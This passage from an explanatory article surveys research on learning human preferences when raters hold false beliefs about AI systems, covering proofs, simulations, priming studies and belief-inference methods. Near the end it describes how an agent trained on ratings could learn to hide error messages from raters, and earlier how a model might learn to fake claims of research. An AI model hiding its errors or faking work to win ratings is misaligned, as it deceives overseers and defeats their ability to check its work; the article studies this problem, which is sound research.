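With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 2 points, the loss is at most 20 points. This is the worst case, where the agent spends all its time in the state that the labeller was wrong about. A tighter bound multiplies $\delta$ by the share of discounted time that the agent spends there. If that share is 5 per cent, the loss is at most 1 point, so a false belief about a situation that rarely comes up should do little harm.

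The theorem requires one-step clips, noiseless answers, a policy that stores a separate choice for every state, and training that follows every answer. A neural network violates the third condition because changing its behavior in one state can change its behavior in others. Another bound covers noisy answers, but Dandekar and colleagues offer it only as a qualitative guide.

The proof also assumes that the ideal belief matches the true values of the best policy that training can produce, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the agent starts in a state where action A is worth 100 and action B is worth 0. Without noise, only the order of the two values affects the labeller's answers. A labeller who thinks A is worth 0.01 and B is worth 0 gives the same answers as one who knows the true values, so this belief can be ideal too. A second labeller, who thinks A is worth 0.01 and B is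 worth 0.02, differs from that ideal belief by only 0.02, which should limit the loss to 0.2 points at $\gamma = 0.9$. But this labeller prefers B, and the agent loses 100 points. The bound holds if the ideal belief matches the true values and not just their order.

### A simulated labeller

Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation that does not depend on the theorem. An agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal without entering either of two cliff cells. To limit its skill, they made it act at random a fixed fraction of the time. A simulated labeller knew the grid and the rewards but could be wrong about that fraction. The labeller compared clips from 100 random runs, and a learning program trained the agent on those comparisons. The table gives the average return, with results for accurate beliefs in bold.

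| Labeller's belief about the agent | Agent never acts at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts at random | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The accurate belief did best in three of the four columns. When the agent acted at random half the time, the labeller who thought it was perfect taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell off.

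The exception is the agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time. A labeller who falsely believed that this agent was perfect trained it to a return of 3.11, the best result for this agent, while one who knew the truth got only 1.47. The 95 per cent margins are 0.15 and 0.17, so the difference is not just noise. The 10 per cent belief also gave the worst results for the two clumsiest agents, although it was closer to the truth than believing they were perfect. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as an accurate one, but in these results labellers with more accurate beliefs did not always train better agents. Labellers' answers also have to be useful to the particular learning program, and a labeller with a flattering view of the agent may sometimes give more useful ones.

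The gain from an accurate belief was also small for the agent that acted at random 30 per cent of the time. Its return was −3.70 with the accurate belief and −4.07 with the belief that the agent was perfect, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

### Does watching a crash change what people prefer?

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real labellers take an agent's skill into account by asking people to compare clips of a self-driving car in a simulator. Beforehand, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower car without trouble (safe priming), another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles (unsafe priming), and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a small mistake. In one pair, for example,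 the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

The researchers collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention and quality checks. They removed eight at random to make the groups equal, which left 138 people, 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. It means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. With no ties, those chances would be 65.5 and 34.5 per cent.

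Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for unsafe priming and 0.847 for safe priming). The results are therefore evidence that the two opposite videos lead to different preferences, but they don't establish that either video alone changes what people would otherwise have preferred. With only 46 people in a group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

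Using only the most confident answers is a more serious weakness. The researchers did this because, in their experience, low confidence on online survey platforms often means someone is rushing or not paying attention. But the videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences. Suppose someone prefers the cautious clip in eight pairs and the fast clip in seven. If the crash makes them less confident about the seven fast choices, their average will look entirely cautious, even though they haven't changed any of their choices. Analysing all the answers would help show whether this happened.

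The study's evidence about what people believed is also weaker than the elf experiment's. After the priming, participants wrote which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the safety of the car they described from 1 to 10. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash, which shows that people had noticed it. But some of them may have become more worried about driving in general, which would also make them prefer cautious clips. The researchers did not use the ratings to estimate how much of the effect came from people's beliefs about the car, and they did not train a car on the answers.

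### The world's dynamics and the agent's skill

The elf experiment changed people's beliefs about the ground, while the driving study was meant to change beliefs about the driver. In the notation of the warehouse example, the first replaces the true dynamics $T$ with the user's belief about them, $\hat T$. The second keeps $T$ but replaces the policy the agent will follow with the labeller's belief about it, $\hat\pi$. Both replacements change the value a person expects from the same clip.

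A labeller's beliefs about the ground are already right or wrong when they answer, but whether they are right about the agent's skill depends on how it behaves after training, which depends partly on their answers. Even an expert would have to guess. Dandekar and colleagues recommend keeping labellers up to date with the agent's actual behaviour, but it isn't obvious that a designer should simply show them how the car drives now. If training improves the car a lot, someone who judges it by its current driving may be too cautious.

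In practice, beliefs about the dynamics are hard to separate from beliefs about the policy. Someone who sees a car skid off the road may conclude that the road is icy, that the tyres are bad or that the car's driving policy is poor. The first two beliefs are about the dynamics and the third is about the policy, but all three would lead the person to prefer slower driving. A system that tries to infer why someone is cautious may therefore identify the preference without knowing which belief caused it. It would need to know the belief to predict what the person would want on a dry road.

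### What people believe about language models

These experiments gave people particular beliefs, so they don't show how often users of real systems are wrong, or in what way. Several studies have compared people's expectations of language models with what the models do.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how to treat another person, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. People earned a bonus if their prediction was close enough to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. More experience with AI didn't make the predictions more accurate.

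He and colleagues describe these errors with a simple formula. If $a$ is what a person would choose, $\bar a$ is the average human choice and $b$ is the gap between the model's choice and that average, the person predicts

$$\rho\, a + (1-\rho)\,\bar a + r\, b.$$

Someone who understands the model has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. A higher $\rho$ means people expect the model to share their own tastes, and a lower $r$ means they expect it to act like an average human. Suppose people give a charity 40 dollars out of 100 on average, the model would give 60, and one user would give 20. If that user has $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$ (invented values), they predict that the model will give 35. They expect the model's choice to differ from their own by 15 dollars when it will actually differ by 40, so they may hand over a decision they should have made themselves.

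This is a false belief about how a system will act on an instruction, like the belief of the user who asks for tea and expects good leaves. Users who hold it have a reason to leave things out, because they assume the model will fill the gaps as they would. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the error may be different for newer ones. He and colleagues expect the tendency to project one's own tastes to last longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same response.

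People also misjudge what the models know. UC Irvine (2025) reports that a study led by Mark Steyvers found people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. In an earlier version of that work, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence. But people's confidence generally remained a less accurate guide to whether an answer was correct than the model's own. Steyvers and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which people were good at predicting another person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at making the same prediction for language models.

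*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Someone can know that it makes mistakes and still trust the wrong answers. The survey does not compare people's estimates of how often AI makes mistakes with actual error rates.

### From wrong beliefs to wrong feedback

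A wrong belief about a language model matters for training only if it changes the feedback people give. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 162 people worked with one of six language models after reading a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Each person used the model to make an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

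Before using their model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a modest one. Both groups' views became more realistic as they used the model, but the gap did not fully close. The quality of their work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. How much people's impressions changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to the quality of their work.

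Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the data behind public rankings of language models, partly measures expectations. Their experiment supports this for overall impressions of a model whose name people think they know. Participants did not choose between two answers, which is the usual way to collect feedback for training. If both answers come from the same model, a high opinion of that model may raise the value of both equally, and under noisy-rational choice the effect would cancel out. It would not cancel out in ratings of single answers, or in comparisons between models whose names the raters can see or guess.

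A false belief could still distort a comparison if it makes one answer look better than the other. Suppose a model that can't search the web gives two answers. In the first, it lists three sources and claims to have checked them. In the second, it admits that it can't check any. A rater who thinks the model can search may prefer the first because it looks well researched, while a rater who knows the truth would prefer the second. If training treats the first rater as well informed, the model learns that people like invented claims of research, even though the rater wanted real research.

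We don't know how often this happens. It is probably rare when raters can see the whole result, as when they compare two birthday poems. It is probably more common when they compare two plans for moving a company's files, because they have to imagine what the AI agent will do when it reaches a locked folder.

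## Can a system infer beliefs and preferences together?

To allow for a user's false beliefs, a system has to find out what they are. It could try to infer them from the same ratings, choices or actions that it uses to learn the user's preferences, but a belief and a preference can explain the same behaviour. The warehouse user who chooses the long path may expect the robot to fall off the edge or may want it to look over the shelves, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

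### Starting with a known goal

Reddy and colleagues separate beliefs from preferences by working in stages. They first observe people carrying out tasks with known goals and infer what those people believe about the dynamics. They then use those beliefs to interpret behaviour in tasks where the goal is unknown. The method assumes that behaviour that looks poor may be near-optimal under the dynamics the person believes in. For example, someone who underestimates inertia brakes too late, but they would stop in the right place if inertia were as weak as they think.

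Suppose the warehouse robot runs a training task in which it knows that the user cares only about speed and avoiding falls. A user who knew the edge was safe would choose the long path 1.8 per cent of the time, while one who expected a 0.2 chance of a fall would almost always choose it. One choice of the long path is therefore about 56 times as likely from the second user, so the choice that misled the robot about the user's preferences is good evidence of their beliefs in this task.

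Programs that learn dynamics usually work from records of a state, an action and the next state. That is no help here, because the recorded next state is what happened and not what the person expected. Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses only the states and the person's actions. In each training task $i$, it assumes noisy-rational choice between single actions. The probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ that the person picks action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp Q_i(s,a)$, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value they assign to that action. This value has to agree with the known reward function $R_i$ and the believed dynamics $\hat T$:

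$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_i(s,a).$$

The program looks for the $\hat T$ and $Q_i$ that make the person's actions most likely while keeping this equation true. In practice it allows small violations. If $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the difference between the two sides of the equation, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

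where the first sum covers the recorded actions and $\rho$ sets the penalty for violations. Each task has its own $Q_i$, but they all share one $\hat T$. The method could in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

Even with known rewards, several versions of $\hat T$ may fit. If the person only ever steers towards one target, the program can explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every button to take them straight there. Reddy and colleagues have two ways to prevent this. One is to use several tasks with different targets, since the same beliefs then have to make sense of all of them. The other is to assume that the person has confused the effects of the available actions:

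$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} T(s' \mid s,b)\, f(b \mid s,a).$$

Here $T$ is the true dynamics and $f(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a person who takes action $a$ expects the effect of action $b$. This formula can describe someone who has mixed up the left and down buttons. But if none of a robot vacuum's actions would take it across hardwood, the formula can't represent a person's belief that the robot can cross it.

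In simulations on a 7-by-7 grid, the users' controls were scrambled and each cell was the target of one task. The program learned the users' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. The assumption about confused actions helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied by location. A standard reward-learning method that assumed correct beliefs learned the wrong rewards from these users, but it learned accurate ones when it used the beliefs the program had inferred. Another program that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage method.

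### People playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. The researchers ran the game with 100 random settings of seven features, such as engine power and game speed. The program searched for the settings under which the players' actions made the most sense. People played as if the game were slower than it was.

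The program then used these beliefs to help the players. When someone pressed a key, it computed where they expected the craft to go and took the action that would come closest to that in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

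This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game worked that way. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. A player who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

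The study also didn't test whether the method could learn a real person's unknown reward function. The researchers tested that only with simulated users.

### Learning both from ratings

A designer may not have any tasks with known goals. GeReL, the method that Gong and Zhang developed, infers the user's beliefs and reward function together from ratings of the robot's behaviour. It assumes that users imagine the policy the robot ought to follow, given what they want and what they believe about the robot, and rate each run by how well it matches. For a run of $n$ actions, the predicted rating is

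$$\hat g = g_{\max} \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/n},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the user has in mind.

For example, suppose the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes three actions, which the imagined policy would choose with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted rating is $10 \times 0.081^{1/3}$, or about 4.3. If the user had different beliefs that raised the third probability to 0.9, the predicted rating would be 9. A rating of 4 is therefore evidence about the user's beliefs as well as their preferences.

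The program describes the reward function by a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of a state, and the believed dynamics by a set of probabilities $\Theta$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any combination of the two, given the ratings $\Gamma$ of the runs $Z$, is

$$p(w, \Theta \mid \Gamma, Z) \propto p(\Gamma \mid Z, w, \Theta)\, p(w)\, p(\Theta).$$

An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of weights and beliefs. GeReL uses variational inference instead, which takes a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the true one. It does this by maximising

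$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\Gamma, Z, w, \Theta) - \log q(w, \Theta)\bigr].$$

The first term is larger when $q$ favours combinations that explain the ratings and were plausible to begin with. The second is larger when $q$ is spread out, which discourages the program from becoming too certain.

To simplify the calculation, GeReL treats $w$ and $\Theta$ as independent within $q$. This is a weakness when the evidence supports two explanations, each pairing a different belief with a different preference. In the warehouse, the robot should conclude that the user either fears a fall and wants speed, or knows the edge is safe and wants the shelves checked. A $q$ with independent parts can't represent these pairings, so the program may settle on one explanation and become overconfident in it.

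Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated users either confused up with down or mixed up all four directions. The table compares GeReL's errors with those of SERD, a joint method adapted for ratings, and those of two methods that assume users' beliefs are correct. These two are GeReL with the users' beliefs fixed at the true dynamics, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer rewards from behaviour.

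| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 and 0.08 |
| SERD (adapted) | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 and 0.57 |
| GeReL with fixed, correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 and 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 and 0.91 |

When up and down were reversed, the methods that assumed users had correct beliefs learned rewards that pointed in the opposite direction, while GeReL learned the right pattern. But the simulated users gave ratings based on a reward function and a false belief, much as GeReL assumes, so the test doesn't show how well GeReL would work with people who rate in some other way.

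The error is also hard to interpret, because it measures the straight-line distance between the true and learned rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. We therefore can't infer how much better the robot would behave from the gap between 12.17 and 26.72.

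### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang then tried GeReL with real people, who rated a robot that fetches coffee for someone in an office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee while holding the umbrella. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot that didn't look human. Both robots performed the same seven runs. The researchers recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 in each after removing those who failed a basic check or finished in under three minutes.

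Before the participants saw any runs, they answered two questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The researchers had set the dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill, the opposite of what people expected. From the ratings, GeReL inferred that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet, which matched their answers. The version that assumed people had correct beliefs inferred that the humanoid group cared less about the robot getting wet.

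The study's only ground truth is one question about beliefs and one about preferences, and the comparison checks only which group had the higher average. Random guessing would get both right one time in four. Both differences were under one point, in groups of 12. The question about preferences may also have measured a belief, because people might care more about a wet humanoid if they think it would break more easily or cost more to repair. The false belief was false only because the researchers had decided how often each robot would spill.

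### Comparisons under a false belief

In a doctoral dissertation, Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, extended the approach to comparisons of behaviour and to tasks with continuous movement. The new method, PrefBias, uses neural networks to represent the reward function and the user's beliefs. It gives each clip $\tau$ a score

$$\hat p(\tau) \propto \prod_t \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr),$$

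and predicts that the user will choose between two clips in proportion to their scores.

The score therefore goes up if the clip shows what the user expected to happen, which can have odd effects. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking safely along an edge, another shows it falling, and the user thought it had a 90 per cent chance of falling. The belief term then favours the clip of the fall by 9 to 1, and only a large enough difference in reward can outweigh this. A real user might instead be pleasantly surprised that the robot stayed up, and prefer that clip.

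PrefBias needs a way to choose among the many beliefs that fit the answers. Gong suggests assuming that the user's beliefs are a distorted version of the true dynamics and starting the search from there. In a navigation task, this gave more accurate estimates of beliefs and rewards than a random start.

The tests used only simulated users, who compared clips in five tasks. In one, the robot could cross ice but might get stuck in sand, while the user believed it would slip on ice and manage well on sand. A standard method sent the robot through the sand, while PrefBias learned to cross the ice. After 800 comparisons, PrefBias matched a program trained on the true reward function in this and another navigation task. It also did better than the standard method at making simulated robots hop and run. In Lunar Lander, with a wind the user didn't know about, neither method matched the program trained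 on the true rewards.

### Can behaviour ever settle the question?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal someone's reward function if nothing is known about how they plan. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$ turns $R$ into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

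Suppose someone makes tea every morning. They may like tea and plan well, hate tea and always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and make tea out of habit. All three explanations fit everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't show which explanation is right.

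The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together, and show that this doesn't work either. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the tea-hater is about as simple to describe as the tea-lover. The person with no preferences is among the simplest to describe, since the program only has to list what they do. An accurate account is probably longer because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They conclude that a system needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't learn these assumptions from behaviour.

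Gong and Zhang reply that the proof depends on an unknown planning process. GeReL fixes that process by assuming that people plan sensibly given their beliefs, so only their beliefs and reward function are unknown. This rules out a person who always does the opposite of what they want, but it doesn't solve the problem, because unrestricted beliefs can have the same effect. For any reward function that ranks one state above another, we can explain whatever the person does by supposing that they expect each action they choose to lead to the better state and all other actions to lead to the worse one. Gong and Zhang accept that the solution still isn't unique and that learning the beliefs as well makes this worse.

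The problem becomes easier if only a few beliefs are plausible. For example, suppose a robot in a north-south corridor of five rooms can move north, move south or stay. One user wants it at the north end but thinks its controls are reversed. Another wants it at the south end and understands the controls. In the middle rooms, both would tell the robot to go south. In the northernmost room, the first user would tell it to stay, while the second would still tell it to go south. If these are the only two possibilities, feedback from that room is enough to tell them apart. It isn't enough if the user could hold a different belief about the controls in each room.

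### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

An inference method may also be wrong about the user's beliefs. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask when a method with a wrong model of human behaviour would still learn a reward function with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data. A method that uses the noisy-rational model will do so if only $\beta$ is wrong. But with any of the standard models, if the user plans with the dynamics $\hat T$ and the system assumes different dynamics, there are reward functions for which it will learn the wrong optimal behaviour.

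A related result in the same paper implies that even perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs may not be enough to infer their preferences. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that two users each expect a 0.2 chance of a fall on the edge path. The first would lose 100 from a fall, while the second doesn't mind falls but loses 20 whenever the robot goes near the edge. Both value the edge path at −16, so they make the same choices between the paths. Since the robot never falls, it should take the edge path for the first user and avoid it for the second. It could tell them apart by asking how bad a fall would be.

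These results show what can go wrong when the learned reward function must have exactly the right optimal policies and the user's reward function could be almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that the negative results may not hold if the system can rule out some reward functions, such as those that penalise the edge itself. They also expected that nearly correct dynamics would lead to roughly the right policies. In their 2024 analysis, which measures the size of the errors, they are more pessimistic about wrong models of behaviour in general, and conclude that a slightly wrong model can make the learned rewards badly wrong.

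### Watching and intervening

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that behaviour in several environments can narrow down the possible reward functions more than behaviour in one. A system may be able to observe the user in different environments by changing the user's situation.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study what such changes can achieve. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with different, unknown probabilities. The user learns from experience but may misperceive the results. With a static bias, they see a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to succeed with probability

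$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

For instance, with $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, an option that succeeds 60 per cent of the time seems to succeed 51 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded at these altered rates would have the same experiences and learn the same things. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices follow exactly the same probabilities, however long they keep choosing. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than chance at telling which user is biased.

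The proof assumes that both users start with the same expectations and choose in the same way, and that the observer doesn't see the results. The last assumption matters for robots, because a robot that knows its own dynamics also knows how often each option succeeds, so it can rule out the altered world. In a simulation, an observer who saw the results could tell the users apart.

Biechy and colleagues' positive result concerns a different bias, confirmation bias, which makes people overlook failures more often as they become more confident in an option. The observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with a strong enough bias and enough initial confidence keeps choosing it. The researchers prove that, after a finite number of forced failures, the observer can tell the two users apart as reliably as it wants. In one simulation, 16 rounds were enough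 to distinguish them well when the observer also controlled the user's choices, and 27 when it didn't.

The interventions therefore do not solve the case the impossibility proof covers. If a user with a static bias never mistakes a failure for a success ($v = 0$), forced failures reveal nothing. Nobody has shown whether watching alone could identify confirmation bias. Both biases distort how people see results, and neither is a false belief about what a robot can do. The experiments used simulated users and language models, so we don't know whether the test would work on people. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

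An honest intervention might be enough in the warehouse. Someone could put up a railing along the edge and tell the user about it. If the user then switches to the edge path, they were probably worried about a fall. If they keep choosing the long path, they may want the shelves checked, dislike the edge for another reason, or distrust the railing.

### Raters who can't see what happened

People can also be wrong about what a system has already done. This is a particular problem for AI agents that work on computers, because a rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models the rater's beliefs with a belief function $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, the probability the rater gives to a course of events $\vec s$ after observing $\vec o$. In one example, an agent that installs software can use a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean either that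 nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error.

If the rater judges a log by its expected value, the rating is

$$g(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s),$$

where $G(\vec s)$ is what the events are really worth to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −2 and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden error gives it $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 8.5$. An agent that fails and hides the error therefore gets 8.5, while one that fails openly gets −2. Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide its errors, even though the rater thinks that is the worst outcome. If the agent then hides errors more often, a belief that was accurate at the start becomes false.

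*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies models of people's beliefs to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. In the installation example, a model of the rater's beliefs would help, but it wouldn't be enough to determine the rater's values, because a developer who knows about the 10 per cent still has one equation with two unknowns. The rating of 8.5 fits values of 10 for success and −5 for a hidden error, but also 9 and 4.

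A rating from a second person with the same preferences but different beliefs would settle which values are right. If this rater thinks that half of empty logs hide an error, they will give the same log 2.5, and only the values 10 and −5 fit both ratings. The developer could also ask directly how bad a hidden error would be. But to use the answer in training, the developer has to know which runs contained hidden errors, so someone or something still has to check what the agent did.

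## Can a plan based on a false belief reveal the user's goal?

A user's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate when a system knows neither. Mechergui and Sreedharan study an easier case, in which the robot already knows what the user believes about it and the user provides a whole plan rather than a rating or a single choice. Their method infers what the user wants from the plan, even if the robot can't carry out the plan.

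In their example, the user who asks for a cup of tea also tells the robot how to make it: fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. A robot that followed the plan would get stuck at the third step, and one that ignored it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

The robot instead simulates the plan in the user's model, where climbing works. At the end of the simulation, there is tea made from good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The user thinks this plan would give them everything they want, so these facts must include their whole goal. Some are only by-products, and the robot has to find out which.

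The robot tries to reproduce the result the user expected, but its steps may be very different from those in the user's plan. The plan can even be one the user would carry out personally. The robot then simulates the plan in the user's model of their own abilities and doesn't need to know what they believe about robots.

### The goal alignment problem

Let $G^H$ be the goal the user states, $G^*$ their full goal and $\pi^H$ their plan. Write $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D)$ for the state that plan $\pi$ leads to from starting state $I$ with the actions in $D$, and use $R$ and $H$ to mark the robot's model and the user's. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has some plan $\pi$ that achieves the stated goal but not the full one:

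$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*.$$

The request "Make tea" is misaligned because the robot can make tea with the poor leaves. The same request would be fine in a kitchen with only good leaves.

The goal alignment problem is to find a plan that achieves $G^*$, if there is one, with as few questions as possible. The robot knows that

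$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\pi^H, I^H, D^H),$$

and it can ask whether any single fact is part of the goal. For example, it could ask whether the user would mind if the tea contained no water. Deciding whether the robot can succeed with a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution.

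The goal can also include things the user wants to avoid, if the model has a fact for their absence, such as "the floor is dry". The 2023 version of the paper assumes that only the final outcome matters to the user. The later version points out that known techniques can turn a requirement about what happens during a plan, such as staying out of the study, into a fact about the final state.

### Which facts to ask about

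The robot first checks that it can achieve the stated goal. It then looks for a plan that achieves every fact in the end state the user expected. If there is one, the robot carries it out without asking the user anything, because the result must include the full goal.

If there isn't, the robot estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the goal. It assumes that the user is roughly rational, so a long plan suggests that they want something that a shorter plan would not provide. Let $C(\pi^H)$ be the number of actions in the user's plan, and let $C(\hat\pi_f)$ be the number in the shortest plan, in the user's model, that achieves the stated goal and fact $f$. Then

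$$p(f \in G^*) \propto \exp\bigl(-\beta\,\lvert C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)\rvert\bigr).$$

The user's tea plan has five actions. Suppose that in the user's model, the robot could make tea from the poor leaves in two actions and could still reach those leaves from the ladder. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives these weights.

| Fact | Shortest plan that achieves it with tea | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 actions | 1 |
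| The robot has used the ladder | 5 actions | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 actions | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 actions | 0.05 |

Wanting good leaves would explain the whole detour, but so would wanting the robot to use the ladder. We can't use the formula to distinguish the goal from the means, because the user believes that every way to get the good leaves involves the ladder. Water gets the lowest weight, although the user certainly wants it, because every way of making tea includes it. The low weight does no harm as long as the robot can provide water.

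The formula also handles only one fact at a time. If the user also wanted a biscuit, and this added one action to the plan, neither wish alone would account for the plan's full length. The formula would give good leaves a weight of 0.37 and the biscuit 0.05.

The robot then ranks its questions by value of information. What it needs to know here is whether it can achieve the user's full goal, so an answer is worth 1 if it settles this. With $p_f$ as the probability that fact $f$ is part of the goal, the value of asking about it is

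$$V^Q(f) = p_f\, V(f \in G^*) + (1 - p_f)\, V(f \notin G^*).$$

Calculating the two values exactly would mean checking every possible goal, so the method approximates them. An answer has a value of 1 if it shows that the user wants a fact the robot can't achieve. Otherwise, its value is the probability that the user wants all the remaining facts that stand in the robot's way. Mechergui and Sreedharan estimate this by multiplying together the probabilities that the user wants each of those facts.

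The robot asks about one fact at a time, in order of value, until one of three things happens:

- The user says yes to a fact that the robot can't achieve.
- The robot can't achieve the facts the user has said yes to together with the stated goal.
- The robot finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, the facts the user has said yes to and all the facts it hasn't asked about.

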